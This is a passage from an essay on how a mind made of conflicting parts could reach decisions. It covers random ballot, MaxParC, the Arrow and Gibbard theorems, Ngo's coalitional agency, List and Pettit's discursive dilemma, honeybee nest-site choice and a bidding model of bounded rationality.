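| Both for their favourites | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Both for the compromise | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only Bettie for the compromise | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Only Alfie for the compromise | 0.42 | 0.82 |

Both parts gain if they both vote for the compromise. But each would gain even more by promising to vote for it and then voting for its own favourite, so they need a way to make the promise binding.

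Heitzig and Simmons propose a voting method called MaxParC, short for Maximal Partial Consensus. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 40 means that the voter approves of the option if fewer than 40% of the ballots don't count as approving it. For each option, the method finds the largest group of ballots whose conditions can all hold at once. It then draws one ballot at random and, among the options approved on that ballot, picks the one with the most approval overall.

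If Alfie rates the compromise 40 and Bettie rates it 60, all 100 ballots approve it and it is certain to win. If Bettie rates it 0 instead, her 40 ballots do not approve it, so Alfie's condition fails and his ballots count for signing today. He can therefore offer the compromise without risk of Bettie taking advantage of him, and she can do the same.

Now suppose Alfie has 75 ballots and Bettie has 25. Voting for their favourites gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Alfie will not agree to a full switch, which would give him only 0.7. But each of them could move 25 ballots to the compromise, leaving Alfie with 50 for signing. The expected values are then

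Alfie: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

Bettie: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

For each ballot that one part moves from its favourite to the compromise, the other moves one too. Each loses a 1% chance of its favourite, worth 0.01, and gains a 2% chance of the compromise, worth 0.014. A one-for-one trade benefits both parts whenever each values the compromise more than half as much as its favourite.

Bettie might hold out for a better rate, since Alfie still gains as long as he moves fewer than seven ballots for every three of hers. The Nash Lottery, another method that Heitzig and Simmons study, reaches exactly this limit. It chooses the probabilities that maximise the product of all the voters' expected ratings, which here means a 1/6 chance of signing and a 5/6 chance of the compromise. Alfie's expected rating is 0.75, the same as without a deal, and Bettie's is 0.58. The Nash Lottery guarantees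 Alfie his share of the votes but, unlike a bargain that starts from the random ballot, gives him none of the gain.

Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions to compare such methods with majority voting. Satisfaction, measured from 0% for a voter's least favourite option to 100% for the favourite, averaged about 67% under several common majority methods, 61% under MaxParC and 57% under plain random ballot. A majority of the simulated voters typically preferred the results of majority methods. MaxParC relied less on chance than random ballot did, and its most likely option had an average winning probability of about 65%. These results come from the method's inventors and from artificial voters, but they suggest that a fair lottery need not lower satisfaction much if it leaves room for compromise.

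### Imaginary delegates and real parts

Newberry and Ord did not want Kira to act on an option that almost all her delegates reject, just because a random draw picked it. They therefore suggested a trick that Bostrom had already used. The delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, which leads them to compromise, but Kira then does whatever got the most votes.

The trick works because the delegates are imaginary and Kira can decide what they believe. Newberry and Ord admit that real members of parliament would eventually see through it. Alfie, with 75 ballots, would notice that the option with the most votes always wins, stop trading ballots with Bettie, and sign every contract he liked. If a mind's parts can learn from past decisions, it has to hold a real lottery to keep them bargaining.

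Credence also fixes the number of delegates in the moral parliament and gives Kira a reason to listen to the minority, since a theory with 10% credence may be the true one. Nothing automatically fills these roles in a mind with conflicting parts. Alfie's love of speed is not 75% likely to be true, so if he has 75 ballots, he must have got them some other way, perhaps from a designer, an old agreement or his ability to overpower Bettie. The case for letting Bettie have a say then rests on fairness, or on the trouble she could cause if Alfie ignored her.

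In Kira's parliament, 90% credence in utilitarianism yields 90 delegates, whether they all represent one theory or are split evenly among ten variants of it. But among real parts, copying a part gives its side more votes, unless the mind has fixed each side's total in advance.

The bargaining does carry over. Parts with different goals can trade votes and look for compromises as delegates can, provided they can keep their promises.

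### What Arrow and Gibbard proved

Two families of theorems limit what any voting rule can achieve. The first concerns rankings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures could turn individual rankings into a ranking for the whole group. He wanted the procedure to meet these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
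- It always produces an ordering, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five when there are at least three options and at least two people.

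Plurality voting, for example, fails the last condition. Suppose a mind has three parts with four, three and two votes. The largest ranks pepperoni first and mushroom second, the next ranks mushroom first, and the smallest prefers anchovy to mushroom and mushroom to pepperoni. Pepperoni wins with four votes to mushroom's three. If the smallest part moves mushroom above anchovy, mushroom beats pepperoni by five votes to four, although no part has changed how it ranks those two.

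Arrow's theorem covers procedures that use only the parts' rankings and produce a single ranking. It doesn't apply to a weighted sum, which also uses the strength of each part's preferences. Arrow thought nobody could meaningfully compare that strength between people. The theorem doesn't apply to random ballot either, because it gives each option a probability instead of ranking them. If the mind adopted the whole ranking on the ballot it drew, it would meet all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. The part that cast the ballot would be the dictator for that decision, and the mind would draw again for the next one.

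The example with three parts also shows how strategic voting can arise. Even if the smallest part still likes anchovy best, it does better to put mushroom first, because it then gets mushroom instead of pepperoni. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, the philosopher Gibbard (1973) proved that if a voting rule leaves nothing to chance and more than two options can win, then either one voter is a dictator or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently.

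Under random ballot, a part never gains by lying about its favourite. The smallest part's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and it then determines the winner. If the part named mushroom, its second choice, it would only move a 2/9 chance from its favourite to mushroom.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that few other rules have this property, which he called being strategy-proof. Each of them picks at random among simpler rules that either use one voter's ballot and ignore the rest, or let only two fixed options win. A mind could, for instance, draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but everyone might dislike both options. When there are at least three options, choosing a dictator at random is the only strategy-proof rule that never selects an option everyone ranks below another.

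Alfie and Bettie both do worse by voting honestly than they would under the compromise. If Alfie has 60 ballots and Bettie has 40, honest votes give them 0.6 and 0.4, while the compromise would have given each 0.7. Gibbard proved that no mixture of dictators avoids such losses in every case. With three or more options, if a strategy-proof rule never produces a lottery that is worse for everyone than some other lottery, it must have one fixed dictator.

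If Alfie and Bettie bargain before they vote, they can reach the compromise, but lying can again benefit them. Alfie could claim that the compromise is worth only 0.55 to him, less than the 0.6 he gets without a deal. Bettie would then give up on a full switch and might accept a trade of 40 ballots each. This leaves a 20% chance of signing and an 80% chance of the compromise, so Alfie gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 and Bettie gets 0.56. Random ballot therefore encourages both honest voting and compromise, but a mind cannot get the full benefit of both at once.

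Accepting slightly imperfect rules doesn't help much. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) studies rules that sometimes choose an option everyone ranks below another. With four options, any strategy-proof rule that gives such an option at most a 5% chance of winning must draw a dictator at least 80% of the time. If one of the four options would beat every rival in a majority vote, a strategy-proof rule can guarantee it no more than a 50% chance of winning. With ten options, that limit falls to 20%.

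Gibbard's 1977 classification of strategy-proof rules and the work of Brandt and colleagues both assume that voters are never indifferent, but many parts of a mind may not care about most decisions. One remedy is to let the parts choose in a random order. Each part narrows the remaining options to those it likes best and leaves any ties to the next part. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), this rule is still strategy-proof and never selects an option when another would be better for some parts and worse for none.

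### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo's theory of coalitional agency makes honesty central to how a mind stays unified. In this theory, agents are coalitions of subagents that cooperate and compete, and the subagents may be coalitions themselves. *Coalitional agency* assumes that an agent's goals behave like subagents aware of their own situation. It also assumes that one of the agent's goals is to make its goals more systematic, and that bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they all develop. Outside incentives affect the bargaining but do not dominate it. Ngo admits that these assumptions are open to dispute. He finds situational awareness plausible for a part as large as a worldview, but less plausible for simpler parts.

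Suppose several parts, each an expected utility maximiser, want to form a coalition. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the coalition should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, and a designer who knew those utilities could build it to do so. The parts can usually learn one another's utilities only by asking, and they may lie. Suppose John and David choose the pizza topping with the highest total of the utilities they report. If David claims that pepperoni is worth 0 to him instead of 2, its total falls from 5 to 3, below anchovy's 4, so he gets anchovy whenever there is no sausage.

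Ngo therefore expects parts that cannot guarantee one another's honesty to choose an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each part does best by reporting its views truthfully. His best-known example is dividing a cake by having Alice cut and Bob choose. If Alice knows nothing about Bob's tastes, she should cut two pieces that she likes equally. Her incentive to do so is weaker if she knows his tastes. If Bob wants only the cherry, she can cut a sliver with the cherry on it and keep the rest.

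Ngo lists some simple procedures that he counts as incentive-compatible:

- Each part has sole charge of one type of decision.
- The mind picks a part at random for each decision.
- The parts vote between two options.
- One part chooses which other part will decide.
- The mind uses different procedures for different types of decision.

Gibbard showed in 1977 that every strategy-proof voting rule is built from putting one part in charge, choosing a part at random and voting between two options, which helps to explain why the list looks like this. Letting one part appoint another adds something only if the appointee knows more, since otherwise the first part would appoint one that agrees with it.

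Each procedure treats losing parts differently. If Alfie alone decides on contracts and Bettie alone decides on repairs, neither has any say in the other's decisions. *Coalitional agency* gives a reason to accept such limits. Organisations tend to become dysfunctional as the boundaries between their departments break down, and a mind that consults all its parts on everything could become dysfunctional too. But a reader suggested that parts with no official say will find ways around the boundaries, whereas parts that are allowed to speak can negotiate.

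Ngo compares four forms that a merged agent could take:

| Form | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A complete policy for every situation | Pareto optimal | Gives no guidance on new problems |
| An expected utility maximiser | Satisfies the axioms of expected utility | Inflexible, and the parts have no way to build it |
| A decision procedure | Flexible, and the parts can build it | Breaks down if parts act strategically; hard to reason about |
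| An incentive-compatible decision procedure | Flexible, possible to build and stable when parts act strategically | Hard to design and to reason about |

The parts would still have to bargain over which procedure to adopt. Ngo suggests they could maximise Nash's product, but leaves open whether they could easily find a procedure close to the best. He favours markets and auctions for predictions and plans, but would settle disagreements about values by random ballot, because no later event shows which part had the right values. Pairs of parts could move their votes to a compromise, and pairs of pairs could then do the same, until the mind had a hierarchy of coalitions. He acknowledges that parts might take extreme positions at the start to win larger concessions.

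### Whether a procedure can be an agent

Ngo himself objects that a decision procedure may have no goals or beliefs of its own, because it only turns the parts' reports into a decision. If someone asks what the house is worth to Alfie and Bettie as a couple, a random ballot can give only Alfie's answer or Bettie's. By contrast, a maximiser is easy to describe, because it does whatever serves its goals according to its beliefs.

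His tentative solution is to treat market prices as the coalition's beliefs and the result of its vote as its goals. The mind could then judge a plan by how closely the plan's likely outcomes match the probabilities the vote gave to each option. How well this works depends heavily on the bargaining before the vote. If Alfie and Bettie vote for their favourites without bargaining, the plan that matches best is a 60–40 lottery, which both like less than the compromise.

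One of Ngo's readers thought the theory unnecessarily restricted what an agent can be, since a single agent could choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would want without being made of parts. Ngo replied that one could equally describe a company as many separate contracts between individuals, but would then miss what its general policies do. The reader answered that this is no reason to define individuals as companies. Both descriptions may predict the same choices, but they differ in how secure the parts are. An agent that has chosen to listen to Bettie can choose to stop, so she keeps her influence only as long as the agent wants her to.

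Another critic predicted that coalitions would be unstable because the parts could pick a leader at random and become an ordinary maximiser. Ngo answered that this is far from Pareto optimal. He is right about Alfie and Bettie, who would get 0.6 and 0.4 from a random draw but 0.7 each from the compromise. His answer is less clearly right for parts that have no compromise available and care only about their expected share.

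How often the mind draws lots also matters. Heitzig and Simmons note that few people would flip a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should be the household's dictator, and that flipping one for each everyday decision would be better. In the five-part mind, the two minority parts can expect to win four of the ten decisions whether the mind draws once or every time. If it draws every time, they have a 0.6% chance of losing all ten. If it draws once to choose a permanent leader, that chance is 60%, and a part that loses the draw can never again affect a choice.

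## Majority judgement on linked questions

Many of the questions a mind faces are linked, so that its answers to some of them determine its answer to another. If its parts vote on each question separately, the mind can contradict itself even when none of the parts does.

Suppose a mind with three parts, Ruth, Sam and Tess, is thinking of buying a house. All three agree that it should buy if, and only if, the house is sound and the price is fair. Ruth thinks both are true. Sam thinks the house is sound but overpriced. Tess thinks the price is fair but doesn't think the house is sound.

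| | P: the house is sound | Q: the price is fair | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | yes |
| Sam | yes | no | no |
| Tess | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Ruth and Sam accept that the house is sound, Ruth and Tess accept that the price is fair, and only Ruth accepts both. Each part is consistent, but a mind that follows the majority on every question accepts that the house is sound and that the price is fair, yet denies that both are true.

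Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) credits its discovery to scholars of law and economics, who found it in courts with several judges. For example, a defendant might be liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. If three judges divide as Ruth, Sam and Tess do, the court will clear him when it votes on liability, but find against him when it votes on the contract and the breach separately. The dilemma also arises with "or". Suppose a mind should leave a building if it smells smoke or feels heat. One part smells smoke, another feels heat and a third notices neither. Most parts deny that there is smoke and most deny that there is heat, but most want to leave.

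The dilemma concerns yes-or-no judgements, not degrees of confidence. If Ruth, Sam and Tess are each certain of their answers, averaging their probabilities gives 2/3 for P, 2/3 for Q and 1/3 for "P and Q". These numbers are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the mind rounds each one to yes or no. A mind could stop at the averages and choose by expected utility, though averaging brings difficulties when the parts also have different goals. But a mind that reasons in steps, or has to give reasons for what it does, needs to treat some answers as settled.

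### List and Pettit's theorem

Majority voting is not the only rule that leads to this trouble. List and Pettit considered any mind or group with at least two members that must judge P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". They proved that no rule for combining the members' judgements meets all of these conditions:

- **All consistent inputs allowed.** The rule has to work for every combination of views the parts might hold, as long as each part's own view is complete and consistent and includes whatever follows from it.
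- **Consistent and complete output.** The whole must accept either a proposition or its denial, never both, and must accept whatever follows from the propositions it accepts.
- **Equal treatment of parts.** If two parts exchange their views, the result stays the same.
- **Equal treatment of propositions.** The whole's judgement on a proposition depends only on what the parts think of that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition. List and Pettit call this systematicity.

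If the rule treats all parts alike and all propositions alike, only the number of supporters can matter, and a number that suffices for one proposition suffices for all of them. In the example, P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so the mind must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not denied "P and Q", so to be complete it must accept "P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it has not accepted.

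The problem remains with any larger odd number of parts. Parts can be added in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both, so the numbers accepting P, accepting Q and denying "P and Q" stay equal. With an even number of parts, half may accept "P and Q" while the other half deny it, and the mind must then accept both the claim and its denial, or neither. The theorem therefore also covers rules that require a two-thirds majority, and even rules that follow the minority. In a sequel, List and Pettit (2004) compared the theorem with earlier results about combining preferences, the best known of which is Arrow's.

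### Ways out, and which parts lose

Under the premise-based rule, the mind's three parts vote only on P and on Q, and the mind draws the conclusion from the results. It accepts "P and Q" and buys the house, although two of the parts, Sam and Tess, think it should not. Sam still influences the decision through the premises, because the purchase would fail if he changed his mind about the walls.

The premise-based rule can even lead a whole to a conclusion that all its parts reject. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay would be bearable. Each worker doubts a different claim, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But every claim passes by two votes to one, so the company buys the guard.

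A mind could instead vote only on the conclusion. It then doesn't buy the house, and only Ruth is outvoted. But the vote gives the mind no reasons for its decision. If a friend asks what was wrong with the house, the mind can't easily blame the walls or the price, because a majority of its parts finds no fault with each. To explain itself, it has to drop a premise. Denying that the house is sound overrules Ruth and Sam, while denying that the price is fair overrules Ruth and Tess, and the vote on the conclusion doesn't settle which premise to drop.

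A third method is to rank the questions and take them in order, voting on each unless earlier answers already settle it. The table compares two such rankings with the other rules.

| Rule | Sound? | Fair price? | Both? | Majority the mind goes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises, then conclusion | yes | yes | yes | Sam and Tess, on the conclusion |
| Conclusion only | open | open | no | none, but the majorities on the premises have no effect |
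| Soundness, then "both", then price | yes | no | no | Ruth and Tess, on the price |
| Price, then "both", then soundness | no | yes | no | Ruth and Sam, on soundness |
| Unanimity on every question | open | open | open | none |

Whoever chooses the ranking therefore chooses which majority loses. List and Pettit see no independent way to tell which propositions should come first, and one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Often nobody chooses the order. List and Pettit imagine a party that announces tax cuts in January and higher defence spending in June, each after a majority vote. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its members may find that their earlier votes have already settled the question. A mind that keeps a record of its judgements is in the same position, and a part that wants a different answer has to reopen an earlier judgement.

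A mind can also leave some questions undecided. With *k* questions, it can accept an answer only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its parts give that answer. For three questions, the threshold is two thirds. Fewer than a third of the parts then reject any given accepted answer, so at least one part accepts them all. Because that part is consistent, the accepted answers can't contradict one another. Ruth, Sam and Tess would have to be unanimous, and they aren't on any question, so their mind would decide nothing. List and Pettit expect that most groups using this rule would be unable to get anything done.

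Allowing gaps in the mind's judgements does not always stop it from going against the majority either. Suppose seven parts out of ten accept P, seven accept Q, and four accept both. The mind accepts P and Q separately but has no judgement on "P and Q". If it then infers "P and Q", it adopts a conclusion that six of its ten parts reject.

The majority view can stand on every question if the parts can be placed in a row so that, on each question, those who say yes are on one side and those who say no are on the other. If Tess is replaced by Una, who thinks the house is neither sound nor fairly priced, the order Ruth, Sam, Una meets this condition. Majority voting then gives exactly Sam's view, because he is in the middle, and Sam is consistent. List proved that this works for any odd number of parts. Ruth, Sam and Tess cannot form such a row, because each is alone on one of the three questions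 and would have to stand at one of the two ends.

Finally, a mind could let one part decide. This overrides the other parts, though List and Pettit mention a milder version in which a chair steps in only when the votes conflict. Random ballot has a similar effect if the mind draws one ballot and adopts all the answers on it. Drawing a new ballot for each question would be a mistake, because with Ruth, Sam and Tess the drawn answers would contradict one another 13 times out of 27.

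### A view that belongs to the whole

*Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011), points out that the aggregation of judgements is central to the book. List and Pettit conclude that a rational group can hold judgements that differ from those of its members. The workers' company is the clearest example, since it accepts a sacrifice that no worker accepts. Someone who asked each worker whether to buy the guard would get three refusals and wrongly predict that the company would refuse too.

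In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit argue that the members' views fix the group's view, with nothing mysterious added, but only when each member's views on all the questions are taken together. Philosophers say that the group's judgements supervene on those of its members. Suppose Sam and Tess both came to think that the house was neither sound nor fairly priced. Ruth would still say that it is both, and they would still say that it isn't. But under the premise-based rule, the mind would now turn down the house it bought before. The votes on the conclusion are the same in both cases, so they can't determine what the mind concludes.

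One also needs to know the rule, because the same Ruth, Sam and Tess make up a mind that buys the house under one rule and refuses it under another. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit describe the resulting independence of the group as "epistemological rather than ontological". The group consists only of its organised members, but an observer will often understand it better by treating it as one agent with views of its own.

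Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, had already argued that any group that declares a purpose will face the dilemma and must solve it by applying the standards of reason to the group as a whole. He considers such groups intentional subjects and even persons. *Group Agency* describes one way a group might do this deliberately. Its members vote on each question, check whether the answers conflict, and if they do, vote on which answer to revise. List and Pettit call this the straw-vote procedure.

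The procedure works less well for Ruth, Sam and Tess. Their mind can restore consistency by accepting the conclusion, by denying that the price is fair or by denying that the house is sound. The first change would give it Ruth's view, the second Sam's and the third Tess's. If each votes for their own view, the result is a three-way tie. Picking the consistent set of answers with the fewest disagreements, counted across all parts and questions, doesn't break the tie, because each of these three sets has four disagreements and rejecting everything has five.

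### Parts that vote strategically

All of this assumes that the parts report what they think. The political philosopher Lars Moen argues that members of real groups often have reason not to. In *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021), he concludes that individuals' strategies explain what groups do, and that talk of a group mind hinders the explanation.

Suppose the mind uses the premise-based rule, and Sam cares only about whether it buys the house. He believes the walls are sound, but if he says so, the mind will buy. So he votes against P. Only Ruth now supports it, so the mind rejects P and does not buy the house. Sam runs no risk by lying, because a vote against a premise can never help the purchase go through. Tess could also block the purchase by voting against Q. If both of them do it, the mind declares the house unsound and overpriced, a view that none of its parts holds.

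The result is the same as if the mind had voted only on the conclusion. Moen claims that the two rules also give the same result when the parts care about the premises instead. Sam and Tess then vote honestly under the premise-based rule, and the mind buys. Under the conclusion-based rule, they vote for the purchase against their own judgement to protect the premises they accept. In his view, the outcome depends on what the parts want and not on the group's rule for correcting itself, so a group mind isn't needed to explain it.

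This second claim depends on what the mind does with the premises once it has rejected the conclusion. If it drops only the premise that the price is fair, it ends up with exactly Sam's view, so he has no reason to lie. Tess does, because the mind now disagrees with her on both premises and her vote alone can change the result. If the mind drops both premises, it agrees with Sam and Tess on one premise each, just as it would if it bought the house, so neither has a clear reason to lie.

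Moen also describes a political party with three members who all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. The party will adopt a policy of cutting emissions if it accepts this claim and two others. Two members oppose the policy, so they vote against all three claims. The party thus denies that emissions cause global warming, although every member believes they do. An agent's beliefs should generally follow the evidence, but the party's do not, even though the evidence is easy to get and every member has understood it. Moen concludes that one can explain the party's error only by looking at its members.

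List and Pettit know that members may vote strategically, and one of their remedies is a culture in which people approve of honesty. Moen answers that this would require members to know one another's true opinions, to want one another's approval, and to approve of honest votes even when a lie would bring the result they prefer. A better voting rule would not remove the need for such a culture. Moen cites a theorem by Franz Dietrich and List (2007), which extends Gibbard's work on voting to linked questions and shows that, among rules that accept all consistent inputs, give rational output and meet a weak condition of responsiveness, only a dictatorship prevents a false report from changing the result.

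Whether the objection applies to a distributed mind depends on the mind's parts. To do what Sam did, a part must be able to report something it doesn't believe, care more about the conclusion than about the premises, and understand at least roughly how the mind gets from one to the other. A part that only recognises shapes has no stake in the purchase and no belief separate from what it reports. For a mind made of such parts, honesty is a much safer assumption than it is for a committee, and List and Pettit's account survives Moen's objection.

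Parts with goals of their own might misreport what they believe, especially if they are as large and as aware of their situation as the worldviews in Ngo's coalitions. A close enough connection may still keep them honest. Alfie and Bettie each have the gist of what the other knows, so Alfie would find it hard to deny a fact he plainly believes. If parts can hide what they know, a mind could behave like Moen's party and deny something obvious because a part of it dislikes what follows. An individual made of strategic parts would therefore face this kind of false belief too, though Moen treats it as a danger only for groups.

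### Whether the whole is rational

The legal philosopher Brian Flanagan accepts the mathematics. In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (Flanagan, 2017), he argues that the intentions people ascribe to groups cannot all be rational and also follow by a rule from the members' attitudes. List and Pettit hold that these intentions are rational, so they conclude that some do not follow from any such rule. Flanagan keeps the rule instead and concludes that group agency is not wholly rational.

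He asks for more than consistency. On his reading of the argument, an agent that finds a conflict among its attitudes has to reflect, going back and forth before it decides what to change. A premise-based rule settles every conflict in advance, so it ensures consistency without reflection. The straw-vote procedure would involve reflection, though Flanagan notes that a vote among three possible revisions can run in a cycle. When a court's majorities conflict, the judges don't normally take a further vote on which one to give up, yet people still speak of what the court intended.

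Flanagan keeps the rule mainly because a group, unlike a person, can't tell us what it intends. We can learn what a person intends by asking her, without knowing what went on in her brain. To find out what a court intends, we have to look at the judges' attitudes and the rule that combines them, so we could never identify a group intention that didn't follow from a rule.

This reason does not transfer easily to a single mind. A person who has settled an inner conflict can say what she has decided, and her listeners need no theory of her parts. Flanagan's argument applies only if one of the parts is speaking. When Bettie says "we want a survey", she may be reporting the couple's decision or her own opinion, and to know which, a listener has to find out how the couple decides.

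### The conditions inside one mind

A critic can also reject the theorem's conditions, and has more grounds to do so for a mind than for a democratic committee. Committees treat members alike partly because the members have a right to equal treatment. A mind may have no such duty to its parts, and some parts will judge particular questions better than others. Suppose Sam is its best judge of walls and Tess its best judge of prices. If each decides the question they know about, the mind accepts P and Q and buys the house. Both experts oppose the purchase, but only because Sam relies on his weaker judgement of the price and Tess on her weaker judgement of the walls.

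List and Pettit themselves call equal treatment of propositions a demanding condition. A person deciding whether to believe something usually considers how well it fits with her other beliefs, and it would be odd to forbid a mind made of parts to do the same. The mind loses little by giving up this condition, but doing so means that some majority will be overruled on some question, and the parts may care a great deal about which question.

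Many minds also don't need a rule that can handle every combination of views. Parts that share senses and a past may seldom disagree as Ruth, Sam and Tess do. When they do, they can compare what they have seen, as the two detectives did. If Tess has found damp behind a cupboard and shows it to Sam, he may give up P, and then a majority rejects both P and the purchase. List and Pettit are cautious about whether discussion leads people to agree, and discussion can do little for parts that have the same evidence but different standards. If Sam and Tess have both seen the damp and disagree about how much a sound house can have, the mind still has to choose which majority to overrule.

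## Competition between parts for control

A mind can also decide by letting its parts compete until one wins, then doing what the winner recommends. Unlike sums, bargains and votes, this method leaves the losing views out of the decision. Whether the losing parts can compete again depends on what the contest does to them.

### Honeybees choosing a nest

A honeybee swarm that has left its hive can move into only one new home. Scouts search for sites, and a scout that finds a good one returns to the swarm and performs a waggle dance, which recruits other scouts to the site. Scouts can also interrupt a dance with a stop signal. In 2012 Thomas Seeley and colleagues published experiments in which scouts committed to one site sent this signal mainly to bees dancing for rival sites. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, a paper on bees looking for food, explains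 that one stop signal seldom ends a dance but that many together hold back recruitment.

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analyse a model of the contest between two sites, A and B. Let *a* and *b* be the fractions of scouts recruiting for each site, and *u* the fraction that are uncommitted. Leaving out random noise, the equation for site A is

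d*a*/d*t* = *γu* − *αa* + *ρau* − *σab*

The left side is the rate at which *a* changes. Each term on the right stands for one process:

- *γu* is discovery. Uncommitted scouts find site A by themselves and start recruiting for it.
- *αa* is abandonment. Scouts for A lose interest without any outside influence.
- *ρau* is recruitment. Scouts for A win over uncommitted ones, and a larger group does so faster.
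- *σab* is inhibition. Scouts for B send stop signals to scouts for A, who become uncommitted.

The equation for site B has the same form. Scouts are quicker to discover and recruit for a better site, and slower to abandon it, but the stop signal is equally strong for both sites. The swarm decides when the scouts for either site reach a quorum.

### How stop signals break a tie

Suppose that the two sites are equally good. The inhibition term is then the same in both equations, so stop signals cost the two groups equal numbers of scouts and do not directly help the larger one. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

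d(*a* − *b*)/d*t* = (*ρu* − *α*)(*a* − *b*)

Any lead that one group gains will grow if *ρu* is larger than *α* and shrink if it is smaller. Stop signals increase *u* by returning scouts from both groups to the uncommitted, and the larger group then recruits more of them.

For example, let *γ* and *ρ* be 2 and *α* be ½. Without stop signals, the swarm settles with 46% of its scouts on each site and 8% uncommitted. *ρu* is then only 0.16, so the swarm is deadlocked. If *σ* is 10, an even split leaves 30% on each site and 40% uncommitted. *ρu* is then 0.8, so even a slight chance lead grows until about 68% of the scouts support one site and 7% the other, unless a quorum ends the contest sooner.

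Pais and colleagues show that the swarm needs a weaker stop signal to break a tie between good sites than between poor ones. At the same signal strength, it may choose at random between two excellent sites but stay deadlocked over two bad ones. The deadlock is useful because it leaves some scouts free to search. In one simulation, it lasted until the scouts found a third, better site, which the swarm then chose. A real swarm cannot wait indefinitely, because it lives on honey carried from its old hive. Pais and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker short of time could gradually strengthen the stop signal until even a poor site wins.

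However, the stronger the inhibition, the more two sites must differ in quality for the swarm to reliably tell them apart. If they differ by less, the swarm may choose the worse site because that site gained an early lead.

A bee that receives enough stop signals becomes uncommitted rather than adopting the rival view, and may later find her old site again or follow either group. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* contrasts this with a model in which bees at the better of two feeders convert their opponents directly. Direct conversion is close to rewriting the losing parts. Stop signals only remove a view from the contest, but they do so before the decision, whereas a losing part in a majority vote can keep its view at least until the votes are counted.

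Scouts lose little by being silenced, because they all need a good home and disagree only about where it is. Parts with different goals would have more reason to object. A swarm also gives no extra weight to scouts that have judged well before, so a larger group with a poor record can silence a smaller one with a good record.

### Bidding for control

An auction can make a part's say depend on its record. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that faces one decision after another and receives a reward after each. Its parts are programs called hypotheses. For every decision, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent then holds an auction:

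1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The highest bidder's recommendation becomes the agent's choice.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that follows.
4. Every hypothesis, including the losers, receives a small allowance.

The winner's wealth therefore changes according to the rule

new wealth = old wealth + allowance + reward − bid

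Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10. A hypothesis with a wealth of 10 bids 6, wins and earns 5. Leaving out the allowance, its wealth falls to 9. If it keeps bidding 6 and earning 5, its wealth will be 5 after five wins, and it can then bid no more than 5. A rival that bids 5.5 and earns 5.5 now takes control, as long as it has at least 5.5 to bid. The rival's recommendation was better from the start, but the agent followed the worse one five times before switching.

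The allowance restores the first hypothesis's wealth until it can outbid the rival, and the agent then tests it again. In the paper's example, the hypothesis in place *i* on the agent's list receives 1/(*ni*²) in round *n*, where the highest possible reward is 1. If the first hypothesis on the list has nothing left after round 100, it needs until about round 270 to save up 1, which is enough for any bid. The second receives a quarter as much, so it would need until about round 5,500. These payments shrink towards zero, so the agent loses less and less reward to failed hypotheses on average. But each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so no failure excludes it permanently.

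Dissent therefore survives in this agent, but a part far down the list may wait a very long time for its next chance. It has no effect on the agent's choices while it waits.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent's expectations do not exceed its rewards on average. They also prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that always yields at least a certain reward, it will come to earn at least that much on average. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly the reward it yields never loses money. Other hypotheses can keep outbidding it only if they deliver higher rewards.

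The auction also works in a case where an all-knowing maximiser fails. An agent can take a certain reward of ½, or choose a second option that gives 1 if the agent's own program picks the certain ½, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its program would know which option it was going to pick. But the other option would then be better, so it would pick that one instead, which is a contradiction. The agent with the auction learns by trial. It gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, so hypotheses that recommend that option run out of money, while a hypothesis that predicts ½ for the certain option is always correct.

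The whole has to do more computing than its parts, however. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, it could always predict the highest reward for a different option. The agent would never test this hypothesis, so it would never have grounds for ignoring it. Oesterheld and colleagues use this argument to prove that no agent of their kind can run within the same limits on computing time as all the hypotheses it considers.

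### What an auction leaves open

Ngo favours auctions of this kind for choosing plans, because they penalise parts that exaggerate how well their plans will turn out.

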